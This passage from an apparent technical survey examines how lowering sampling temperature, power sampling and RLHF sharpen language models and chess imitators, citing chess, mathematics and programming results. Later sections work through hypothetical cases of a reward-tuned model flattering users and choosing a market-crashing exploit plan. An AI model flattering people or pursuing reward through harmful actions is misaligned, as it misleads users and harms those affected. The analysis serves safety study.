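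### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, a free online chess site. The site's database holds about a billion games for the ten months they used. They trained small language models of 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300 and a third from those rated up to 1500. The records ended with the result of the game, but the training didn't favour the winner's moves.

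Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, at three difficulty levels. At a temperature of 0.001, where sampling is almost greedy, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. This rule probably doesn't explain the gain at low temperatures, since extra attempts help a sampler more when its outputs vary.

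To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to assess moves in 100 games by the model capped at 1000:

| Temperature | Average chance of winning after the move | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is among Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points, with much larger gains in a few positions. This is consistent with sharpening removing occasional blunders, which matter a lot over a whole game. A player with an independent 5% chance of blundering on each move has only a 14% chance of getting through 38 moves without a blunder.

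The table is also evidence against the simple version of noisily rational choice. If players valued only winning, judged their chances correctly and had no habits, a greedy imitator would nearly always agree with Stockfish. This one agreed less than a third of the time. That figure overstates how far its moves fell short, because Stockfish's second choice is often about as good as its first, and the imitator copied the players imperfectly. Still, the most common move among these players seems to give a better chance of winning than a typical move, but it isn't reliably the best move.

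The model capped at 1500 never exceeded its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform. In positions that came up often enough to compare, players' choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in this way. Players at 1500 would then tend to make the same mistakes, and choosing their most common move wouldn't correct them.

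Alternatively, such a small network, which never sees the board, may be unable to play much above 1500 whatever it learns from. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Mixture of Masters*. They took the same three models, and a fourth of the same size that had learned from players of all ratings, and trained them further on grandmasters' games. The versions built on the fourth model were clearly stronger, so network size doesn't seem to have been the limit. However, the models may have differed in other ways, including how long they had trained.

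### Maia's human mistakes

Maia, an earlier family of imitators, shows both kinds of mistake. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks, each on 12 million Lichess games from a narrow rating band between 1100 and 1900. Maia always plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability and doesn't search ahead. The networks matched people's moves up to 52.9% of the time, compared with at most 46% for the versions they tested of Stockfish and Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself.

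The Lichess post *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) reports that every version of Maia plays above the level of its training data. It compares the weakest version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Lichess has listed that version with a rating of 1510 in rapid games, about 400 points above the players it imitates.

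The committee effect may not fully explain Maia's strength. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out very fast games and moves made with less than 30 seconds remaining, so Maia imitates players who are not in time trouble, whereas human ratings include games that people lost in a rush. Comparing Maia with itself at T = 1 would separate the two effects, as the temperature tests in *Transcendence* do for that paper's models.

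Other measurements fit the committee explanation. The Maia trained on 1100-rated players predicted 1200-rated players best, and most of the other versions listed in the paper also best predicted players rated slightly higher than those they were trained on. The Maias for 1100 and 1900 chose the same move in 65% of positions. Weaker players apparently share many of the stronger players' preferences but follow them less consistently, and sharpening can remove that kind of difference.

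Maia also keeps some of the errors its players share. According to Anderson and colleagues, when a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. Maia plays the move it predicts, so in those cases it would have made the same blunder. In one position, the Maias predict that players fall for a tempting pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. A low-rated Maia would play that move every time in that position, more consistently than the people it learned from.

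Human habits also survive sharpening. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) had Maia and Leela play as a team against Stockfish and compared their suggestions when they disagreed. Most of the human biases it examined seemed to appear in Maia's moves, but one, a reluctance to move pieces backwards, did not.

### The same effect with invented facts

Chess players' mistakes are partly independent and partly shared, and nobody controls the proportions. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used an artificial setting where they could control them. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, gave each simulated writer a partly false version of those facts, and trained GPT-2 on the writers' output.

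When each writer knew only 20% of the facts and the writers' errors were independent, a model trained on 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At T = 1, its accuracy stayed close to a single writer's. Greedy decoding picks the most common answer, and the false answers were scattered over many names, so the true answer only had to be more common than any one of them.

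Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote is unreliable. An imitator can still do better than any single writer if people write more about subjects they know well. In a second experiment, each writer knew 1% or 10% of the facts. The model could reach high accuracy if there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about what they knew. This improvement depends on who contributes to p in each context, and even an unsharpened imitator can benefit.

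They also describe a third route, in which a model combines facts that no single writer knew all of. This depends on how the network generalizes from its training data, so an imitator may outperform its sources for reasons other than its temperature.

### How far can this go without a measure of winning?

At each step, greedy decoding can play only the move to which the imitator gives the highest probability. Over a whole game, this can produce play that no individual in the data could sustain, but it can't produce a strong move that one player in twenty finds when a weaker move is more popular. Repeating the process doesn't help, because a second imitator trained on greedy games would have no disagreement left to average out in any position. Zhang and colleagues write that their results show the removal of errors and offer no evidence of solutions beyond human experts.

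Imitating better players raises the strength an imitator can reach, but perhaps by less than one would expect. Frisoni and colleagues trained a separate imitator on each of ten grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2,817. With greedy decoding, the imitators scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, up from 54.1% before the grandmaster training. They lost some games by making illegal moves. When only legal moves were allowed, the best five scored 76% to 79%, still far below what a grandmaster would score against so weak an opponent. The networks had learned to copy many of the grandmasters' moves without learning the calculation behind them.

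Frisoni and colleagues also argue that pooling players blurs their styles and suppresses rare but effective strategies. A system that switches between five of the grandmaster imitators during a game beat a single model trained on the grandmasters' pooled games. It also beat systems of the same design whose parts were trained on randomly shuffled games, so its larger size doesn't explain the result. Greedy decoding evidently removes some skill when the imitator is trained on a mixed population.

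More recent work shows a similar pattern at a larger scale. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network of 210 million parameters on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. When it always played its most probable legal move, it reached 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. That scale differs from Lichess's, so the result doesn't show whether the network outplays the people it learned from. Further training on games by players rated 2200 and above raised its rating to 1890. *Maia-2* (2024) takes the players' ratings as an input, which lets a user ask for stronger play without lowering the temperature. Both methods improve the imitator by changing p.

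To go further, developers usually add something that evaluates positions. Badanin's survey describes Matilda, a 2026 system that adds engine search to a human imitator to predict the moves of very strong players. Allie, the program in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also adds a little search, to be an even match for players at every level. Search makes imitation of ordinary players less accurate. Even a small amount lowered Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

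A measure of winning makes a large difference. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that Leela can go from random moves to a rating of 3000, which is beyond any human, in 12 million games, the same number used to train each Maia. Leela learns from games against itself, and its training and search both use estimates of who will win. An imitator of such a system also inherits preferences closer to the goal of winning. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) tested a chess network that apparently learned as Leela does, not from people. The network was rated 2268 at T = 0 and 1367 at T = 1.

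Even then, the most probable move isn't always the winning one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, studied a network that imitates the output of Leela's search and solves 93.9% of 100,000 chess puzzles in a single pass. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, it ranked the winning move second, so lowering the temperature would have made that move less likely. They raised its accuracy to 94.9% by training it further on the outcomes of games against itself, which put some of those moves first.

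## Does sharpening produce more correct answers?

A chess engine could grade every move an imitator chose. Math problems and programming exercises allow a similar check on written answers, because each answer is right or wrong. Since 2024, several groups have used such problems to test whether a language model's more probable answers are more often correct.

### Hidden knowledge

A model that trains on its own output, with no outside feedback, can't gain new information. Huang and colleagues ask how such a model could still improve. Their explanation is that it has "hidden knowledge", meaning that it can recognize good responses that it seldom writes. Since log p is easy to compute but hard to maximize, extra search can find good answers that one ordinary sample would miss, provided that the responses with the highest log p also tend to be the best.

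The search works only if p gives those answers enough probability. A method that draws samples and compares them can choose only from the responses it has drawn, and a response with a probability of 1 in 200 takes about 200 draws to appear, on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples such a method needs is at least proportional to the average of 1/p(y*) over prompts, where y* is the most probable response. That average can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

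Greedy decoding finds the most probable response whenever that response has more than half the total probability, because each of its tokens must then have a probability above one half. Searching for the most probable response can improve on greedy decoding only when no response has more than half the probability.

### Choosing the most probable of 50 answers

Huang and colleagues tested seven models, all further trained to follow instructions, so none was a pure imitator. They used up to 256 questions from each of six tasks: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), logic puzzles (ProntoQA), and college questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each question, they sampled up to 50 responses at T = 1 and kept the one with the highest log p. They then compared the accuracy of the chosen responses with that of greedy decoding.

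Selection by log p beat a single ordinary sample for every model on every task. Compared with greedy decoding, every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved, but some combinations of model and task showed no improvement. Correct responses tended to be more probable in every combination examined. For any threshold on log p, the share of correct responses above it was at least as large as the share of incorrect ones.

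Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 draws, and further draws sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was a weak model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, whose log p was a bad guide to correctness. The other was the preference for short responses that had also produced the blank translations. A response that skips its working can have a higher log p than one that shows it, which lowered GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's accuracy on GSM8K.

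Two other scores generally gave larger improvements. One was log p divided by the number of tokens, which reduces the bias towards short responses. The other was a majority vote, which selects the most common final answer among the samples, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

With 50 draws, the models almost always produced at least one correct response, so choosing among the responses was the harder part. This result overstates the models' ability on some tasks. ProntoQA questions are true-or-false and the college questions are multiple choice, so 50 guesses would usually include the right answer.

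Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned each of two models on its own best-of-50 responses. Relative to greedy decoding with the original model, accuracy rose by 19.2% for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, 12.5% on ProntoQA and 1.8% on GSM8K, and by 8.9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations of model and dataset where best-of-50 had looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

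### Rewriting an answer step by step

Best-of-n compares responses only once they are finished. Karan and Du's approximate sampler for the power distribution instead revises a single response as it grows, trying ten random rewrites for each block of 192 tokens. It uses a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings, which accepts a rewrite with probability

A = min{1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)]}

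where q(new | old) is the chance that the rewriting step turns the old version into the new one. The q terms correct for the fact that the model already tends to propose probable text. Without them, the sampler would count that tendency twice.

The rule is simplest when the model proposes rewrites at T = 1. The q terms then cancel one power of p, and the ratio becomes [p(new)/p(old)]^(α−1). With α = 4, the sampler always accepts a rewrite that is more probable than the old version, and accepts one that is half as probable with probability 1/8. With unlimited attempts, the procedure converges on the power distribution, but no step checks whether the answer is right.

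Karan and Du compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the others. They trained the GRPO models on problems from MATH. The tests included MATH500, with 500 competition problems; HumanEval, with 164 programming exercises; and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four options. They also included AlpacaEval, which has no right answers. Its score is how often GPT-4-turbo, acting as judge, prefers the model's response to one that GPT-4-turbo wrote.

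| | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.6 |
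| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.6 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.7 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics, the subject used for GRPO training, and beat it on programming. The comparison is less informative for Phi-3.5-mini because GRPO lowered that model's HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling's lead of almost 60 points over GRPO on that benchmark partly reflects this drop.

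In mathematics and programming, lowering the temperature achieved roughly 60% to 80% of power sampling's improvement over ordinary sampling, depending on the model. Lowering the temperature takes no extra computation.

Power sampling needs far more computation than ordinary sampling. It multiplies the number of tokens generated by the number of rewrites per block times the length of the text, divided by four times the block size. With 10 rewrites per block and blocks of 192 tokens, the average mathematics answer of 679 tokens requires 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84, times as many tokens. The multiplier grows with length, reaching 40 for a response of 3,072 tokens, the longest allowed.

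### Cheaper ways to sharpen

Two methods published in 2026 reduce this delay. Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, generates several candidates in parallel and gives each a weight. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the others. It takes little longer than ordinary decoding but uses more of the hardware. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates how probable a candidate's continuations are by sampling some of them, which removes the rounds of rewriting and cuts the delay more than tenfold.

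Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*. With Qwen2.5-7B, the original sampler scored 70.6% on MATH500, Scalable Power Sampling scored 70.8% and Power-SMC scored 71.4%. On HumanEval, however, the two faster methods scored about 76%, while the original scored 62.2%.

Training can also build the sharpening into the model. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a sampler with 16 candidates improved the original model's score by 12.4 points. After training to imitate the sharpened distribution, the model scored 11.6 points above the original with a single response. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more points.

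### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers work for a simpler reason than their theory suggests. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 candidates and α = 4, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the candidates were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones, and the final texts had just six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed how probable the outputs were, although true samples from the power distribution should become more probable. As α rose, Karan and Du's sampler acted more like a hill-climber, accepting rewrites almost entirely because they had higher likelihood.

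A cruder method reproduced most of the gain. It generates 16 candidates at low temperature, keeps the four most probable after every 64 tokens, and copies them to get back to 16. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. On GPQA it did worse than Power-SMC for all three models, but ordinary best-of-16, scored by average log p per token, did slightly better. The improvement seems to come from selecting probable text, and the exact proportions seem to matter little.

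Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution itself at α = 4. When they did this with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, its responses became very short, and they report no score for it. This is direct evidence that approximate samplers avoid very short outputs because they fail to reach the distribution they target, which explains why Karan and Du's answers didn't shrink as translations had.

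The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B didn't collapse. It scored 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the best results of any method Talwar and colleagues tried with that model. They suggest that chat training had already taught it suitable response lengths. For Phi-3.5-mini, the more faithful approximation scored 43.6% on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%. So matching the power distribution more closely helped one model, hurt another and made a third unusable.

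### When more sharpening helps

Xiao and colleagues derive a condition for when sharpening helps on a given question. Let P be the probability that a draw from the power distribution is correct. If α rises slightly, responses with above-average log p gain probability and the others lose it. In symbols, the probability Q(y) of a response changes at the rate

dQ(y)/dα = Q(y) × [log p(y) − mean of log p under Q]

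Adding this up over the correct responses gives

dP/dα = covariance of correctness and log p

When each answer is either right or wrong, the covariance equals P(1 − P) times the difference between the average log p of correct responses and that of incorrect ones, where P is the probability of a correct response. Sharpening therefore helps only while correct responses have the higher average log p, and both averages change as α rises.

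The effect can also reverse. Suppose four correct responses have a probability of 0.10 each, one wrong response has 0.15, and 45 other wrong responses, all giving different answers, have 0.01 each.

| α | A single draw is correct | A single draw gives the leading wrong answer | Winner of a large majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 15.0% | Correct answer |
| 2 | 59.7% | 33.6% | Correct answer |
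| 4 | 44.1% | 55.8% | Wrong answer |
| 8 | 13.5% | 86.5% | Wrong answer |

Mild sharpening removes the 45 scattered errors. Most of the remaining probability is then split between the correct responses and one wrong response. Because the wrong response is more probable than any single correct response, further sharpening shifts probability towards it.

Real questions vary in the same way. Xiao and colleagues took 20 problems from MATH500 and drew 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each of five values of α from 1 to 16. One problem reached its highest accuracy only at α = 16, while others did best at intermediate values. The best single value for the whole set, α = 2, fell short of each problem's highest accuracy by an average of 13 percentage points. Karan and Du's choice, α = 4, fell short by an average of 17.

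They propose adjusting α for each question. Since the correct answer isn't available, the method checks whether the answers that most samples agree on also have higher log p, and raises α if they do. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at α = 4. However, their method takes a majority vote over many samples, while the fixed-α score comes from single responses, so part of the gain may come from voting.

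### Why a vote can get worse

In the invented example, a single draw at α = 4 is slightly more accurate than one at α = 1, but the majority vote changes from right to wrong. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found the same pattern in real models. In one representative setting on competition mathematics, the typical probability of a correct response across problems rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to minus 7.2.

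Yang and colleagues point out that a vote adds up support from every response that reaches the same answer, whereas the power distribution sharpens each response before that support is added up. Under the power distribution, a correct answer that students can reach by several methods can therefore lose to a wrong answer with one dominant derivation, a problem they call coverage mismatch.

The other reason, "dose mismatch", is that the same α has very different effects on different problems. At α = 4, if one response's log p is 2 higher than another's, sharpening multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e⁶, or about 400. If the difference is 20, the factor is about 10²⁶. Long solutions can easily differ by that much, and one response then decides the vote.

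For their main tests, Yang and colleagues drew eight ordinary responses per problem from each of three models. The problems came from BigCodeBench (programming), LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics) and PHYSICS (university-level physics). They compared an equal vote with one that weighted each response by p³, which imitates drawing from the power distribution at α = 4. Programs have no short answer to count, so the method instead chose the program most representative of the group.

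| | First response | Equal vote | Power-weighted vote | Repaired vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Nemotron-4B | 17.5% | 24.4% | 22.5% | 24.6% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| BigCodeBench, Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 33.4% | 34.8% | 34.9% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-4B | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
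| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-8B | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-4B | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% |

Power weighting did worse than an equal vote in seven of the nine cases. It beat the first response alone in seven of the nine, so the results don't show that sharpening usually makes a single answer worse. In the other two, Nemotron's scores in mathematics and physics, favouring the more probable responses did worse than taking one at random. The bias towards short responses that Huang and colleagues found may be part of the cause.

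The repair, called Relative-Rank SoftSat, replaces log p with a response's rank among the samples for that problem. Higher-ranked responses get more weight, but the increase tapers off and stops at the top quarter. With eight samples, the most probable response gets less than twice the weight of the least probable one. Compared with an equal vote, the largest loss was 1.0 point and the largest gain was 1.5, so log p added little to voting.

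The repaired method is closer to a quantilizer on log p than power sampling is. Like a quantilizer, it ranks responses by log p, ignores the size of the gaps, and limits how far any response's probability can rise. Apart from small adjustments for a finite sample, Yang and colleagues' settings prevent any response from becoming more than about 1.23 times as probable as it was under p. That gives an effective quantile of at least 0.81, whatever the length of the text. They introduced the cap to protect accuracy, but it also limits harm.

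### Where a lower temperature changes little

The large gains from low temperature in Karan and Du's experiments don't carry over to every model and test. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, measured accuracy on two American mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and the harder AIME 2024. Their results and those of two other 2026 papers include several cases with almost no gain:

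| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 35.0% | 50.2% | 52.5% | Tomihari and Sato |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 8.3% | 13.3% | Tomihari and Sato |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AMC 2023 | 16.9% | 15.6% | 22.5% | Tomihari and Sato |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.9% | Talwar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9% | 35.1% | 35.8% | Talwar and colleagues |
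| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.0% | Talwar and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2% | 36.6% | 42.4% | Xiao and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, MATH500 | 49.2% | 41.2% | 49.4% | Xiao and colleagues |

The effect of low temperature seems to depend on how the model was trained. Talwar and colleagues found that it raised the MATH500 score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 39.0% to 63.1%, but raised the instruction-tuned version's score by only 2.3 points. Instruction tuning had probably already removed much of the stray text that a low temperature would suppress. For DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, low temperature reduced the score by eight points.

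The effect also depends on the subject, though not consistently. The same low-temperature setting that did not change DeepSeek-Math-7B's score on MATH500 raised its GPQA score from 33.3% to 43.0%, while power sampling raised it only to 34.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge rates general helpfulness, Karan and Du found that low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 5.3.

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The standard error on GPQA's 198 questions is more than three percentage points, and each of AIME 2024's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. Results also vary between research groups. For Phi-3.5-mini on GPQA, Karan and Du report 36.4% with their power sampler, and Talwar and colleagues report 28.0% with Power-SMC.

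### A correlation that nobody enforces

Because none of these samplers checks an answer before returning it, Xiao and colleagues' covariance formula is a good description of what sharpening can achieve. The derivation works for any fixed score, so we can replace correctness with utility. Mean utility then changes with α at a rate equal to the covariance of utility and log p.

In the four-plan example, that covariance is about −1.47 under p because the more profitable plans are rarer, so sharpening reduces the mean. The covariance is usually positive for answers to mathematics problems, though the imitation objective doesn't require either sign. It may be positive there because worked solutions in the training data are mostly correct and mistakes take many different forms, as the chess players' errors did. If one misconception about a question is common, the correlation can reverse for that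 question even if it holds for the subject as a whole.

The evidence is strongest for school and competition mathematics and for short programs, mostly in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It is mixed for graduate-level science questions and general helpfulness. All of these tests grade text that a model produces, and none requires the model to carry out a long plan in which each action changes the situation for the next.

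The correlation between probability and correctness may not hold for long plans. A careful plan has more steps than a careless one, and each step lowers its probability. People may rarely have faced the situation, in which case p reflects what they do in more familiar ones. A long plan may also have no short final answer on which separate attempts could agree, so the majority vote that restored accuracy in Yang and colleagues' experiments would be hard to apply.

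Accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, which is reasonable for a mathematics test but not for actions. Suppose 90% of an imitator's plans are sound, 9% contain a minor error that does 1 unit of harm, and 1% contain a serious error that does 1,000. If the serious error is a common habit with a standard form, sharpening might raise the sound plans to 95%, cut the minor errors to 3% and double the serious ones to 2%. Accuracy would rise by five percentage points, but average harm would rise from about 10 units to about 20.

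## What changes once the model has been trained on a reward?

Several of the models in those tests were first trained to imitate people, then trained further on people's preferences or on problems with known answers. Their probabilities therefore depend partly on what scored well in training, so lowering the temperature can favour high-scoring outputs as well as common ones.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to raise the average reward r, minus a price λ on its KL divergence from the original distribution p:

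J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − λ Σ Q(y) log[Q(y) / p(y)]

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the KL penalty is needed because, without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the single text with the highest reward. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only one text.

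With the penalty, the best solution is

Q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The formula for Q* implies that r(y) equals λ log[Q*(y)/p(y)] + λ log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the p terms and leaves

J(Q) = λ log Z − λ × (KL divergence of Q from Q*)

The first term is constant and the divergence can't be negative, so J is highest when Q equals Q*. Using log p as the reward gives p raised to the power 1 + 1/λ, the low-temperature sampler derived earlier.

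### Plain and flattering answers

Raising the ideal tuned distribution to the power α gives

Q*(y)^α ∝ p(y)^α × exp(αr(y)/λ)

A lower temperature therefore strengthens the pull of the reward by the same factor as the pull of the original probabilities.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem. An imitator gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time. Raters somewhat prefer flattery, so r/λ is 0 for the plain answer and 3 for the flattering one. Tuning therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(3), or about 20. The table shows how often each model flatters the user, and the last column shows the result for a weaker reward.

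| | Imitator | Tuned, r/λ = 3 for flattery | Tuned, r/λ = 2 for flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 10% | 69% | 45% |
| T = 0.5 | 1.2% | 83% | 40% |
| T = 0.25 | 0.02% | 96% | 31% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The same change in temperature nearly eliminates flattery in the imitator but makes it much more common in the first tuned model. It makes flattery slightly less common in the second tuned model, where the reward is too weak to make flattery the most probable answer. Greedy decoding picks the answer with the highest log p + r/λ, so it picks flattery only if flattery's reward advantage exceeds λ ln 9, or about 2.2λ.

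With the tuned model, a designer can also redirect the score without changing p, which was impossible when the score was log p. If the designer penalizes flattery by retraining from the same imitator with r/λ = −3, the tuned model flatters about 0.6% of the time at T = 1 and 0.003% at T = 0.5. The imitator and the sampler are the same as before, but lowering the temperature now reduces flattery.

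The limit on harm depends on which distribution we compare with. At T = 0.5, the first tuned model flatters 1.2 times as often as it does at T = 1, but 8.3 times as often as the people it was first trained to imitate. Its effective quantile relative to those people is therefore 0.12, close to a 0.1-quantilizer's. A developer who measures harm in the tuned model and then lowers the temperature might see harm increase only slightly, although most of the change from human behaviour happened during training.

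### Rewards and cut-offs respond differently

Korbak and colleagues call KL-penalized training a form of Bayesian inference. The imitator's distribution p is the prior, and the reward provides evidence about which outputs are wanted. They argue that the method succeeds by approximating a sensible target distribution rather than by maximizing reward. Reward training degenerates without the penalty, and other methods that approximate a target distribution work well even though they are not reinforcement learning.

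On this view, a tuned model is an updated imitator rather than an agent seeking reward. That may describe the training better, but lowering the temperature still raises exp(r/λ) to the power α, whether we call that factor evidence or an incentive.

The effect of sharpening depends on the form of the preference. Korbak and colleagues note that some preferences are all-or-nothing, such as a rule that a chatbot must never swear. The target is then p with each output's probability multiplied by 1 if the output is permitted and 0 if it isn't, then rescaled. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so sharpening such a model doesn't enforce the rule any more strongly, though it does favour the more probable permitted outputs.

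A quantilizer's output has this all-or-nothing form because every action is either above the cutoff or below it. In the four-plan example, the 0.1-quantilizer crashes the market 1% of the time. If a designer trained an imitator on those choices, as Carey did with filtered demonstrations, and sampled it at T = 0.5, the rate would fall to about 0.01%. If the designer instead uses money directly as the reward, with λ = 10, the ideal tuned model chooses the exploit 95% of the time at T = 1 and 99.9% at T = 0.5. With λ = 20, the exploit's reward no longer makes up for its rarity, so lowering T from 1 to 0.5 reduces its rate from 12% to 4%.

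Best-of-n approximates a quantilizer on rare, high-scoring outputs. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that it also roughly approximates the reward-tilted distribution. This result needs strong assumptions, including that the rewards of ordinary samples follow one or more overlapping bell curves. For a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's formula gives λ of about 0.73 for ten draws and 0.32 for a thousand. As n grows, λ falls, so the tilted distribution moves further from p.

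### Amplifying the raters' majority

RLHF can strongly sharpen preferences before anyone changes the temperature. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population of raters who disagree about two answers. The standard reward model assumes that the share s of raters who prefer an answer depends on the difference in reward:

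s = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

If the reward model fits these shares exactly, the ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to p × s^(1/λ). Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers, λ is 0.1 and the original model gave both equal probability, the tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

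The flattery example needs a much smaller majority. At λ = 0.1, r/λ = 3 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.3, which means about 57% of raters preferred flattery. Tuning turns this preference into a 69% rate of flattery, even though only 10% of the original answers flattered the user. Tuning and then sampling at T = 0.5 together have the effect of raising the raters' shares to the 20th power.

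Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which gives the same weight to its log p term and its entropy (variety) term. They propose *Soft Preference Learning*, which weights the two separately. Writing η for the weight on entropy and keeping λ for the weight on log p, the objective becomes

mean of r + λ × (mean of log p) + η × (entropy of Q)

and its solution is

Q(y) ∝ p(y)^(λ/η) × exp(r(y)/η) = [p(y) exp(r(y)/λ)]^(λ/η)

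This is the ordinary tuned distribution with a whole-text temperature of η/λ. Setting η equal to λ gives standard RLHF, while setting it to half of λ would give T = 0.5. If η is 1, each answer's probability is proportional to the share of raters who prefer it, apart from a weak factor of p^λ. With η = 1 and λ = 0.1, the model in the flattery example would flatter 52% of the time.

They tested the method on Mistral-7B, an open language model, against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same ideal solution as RLHF. They trained models with their method at whole-text temperatures from 1 to 11 and sampled the ordinary DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5.

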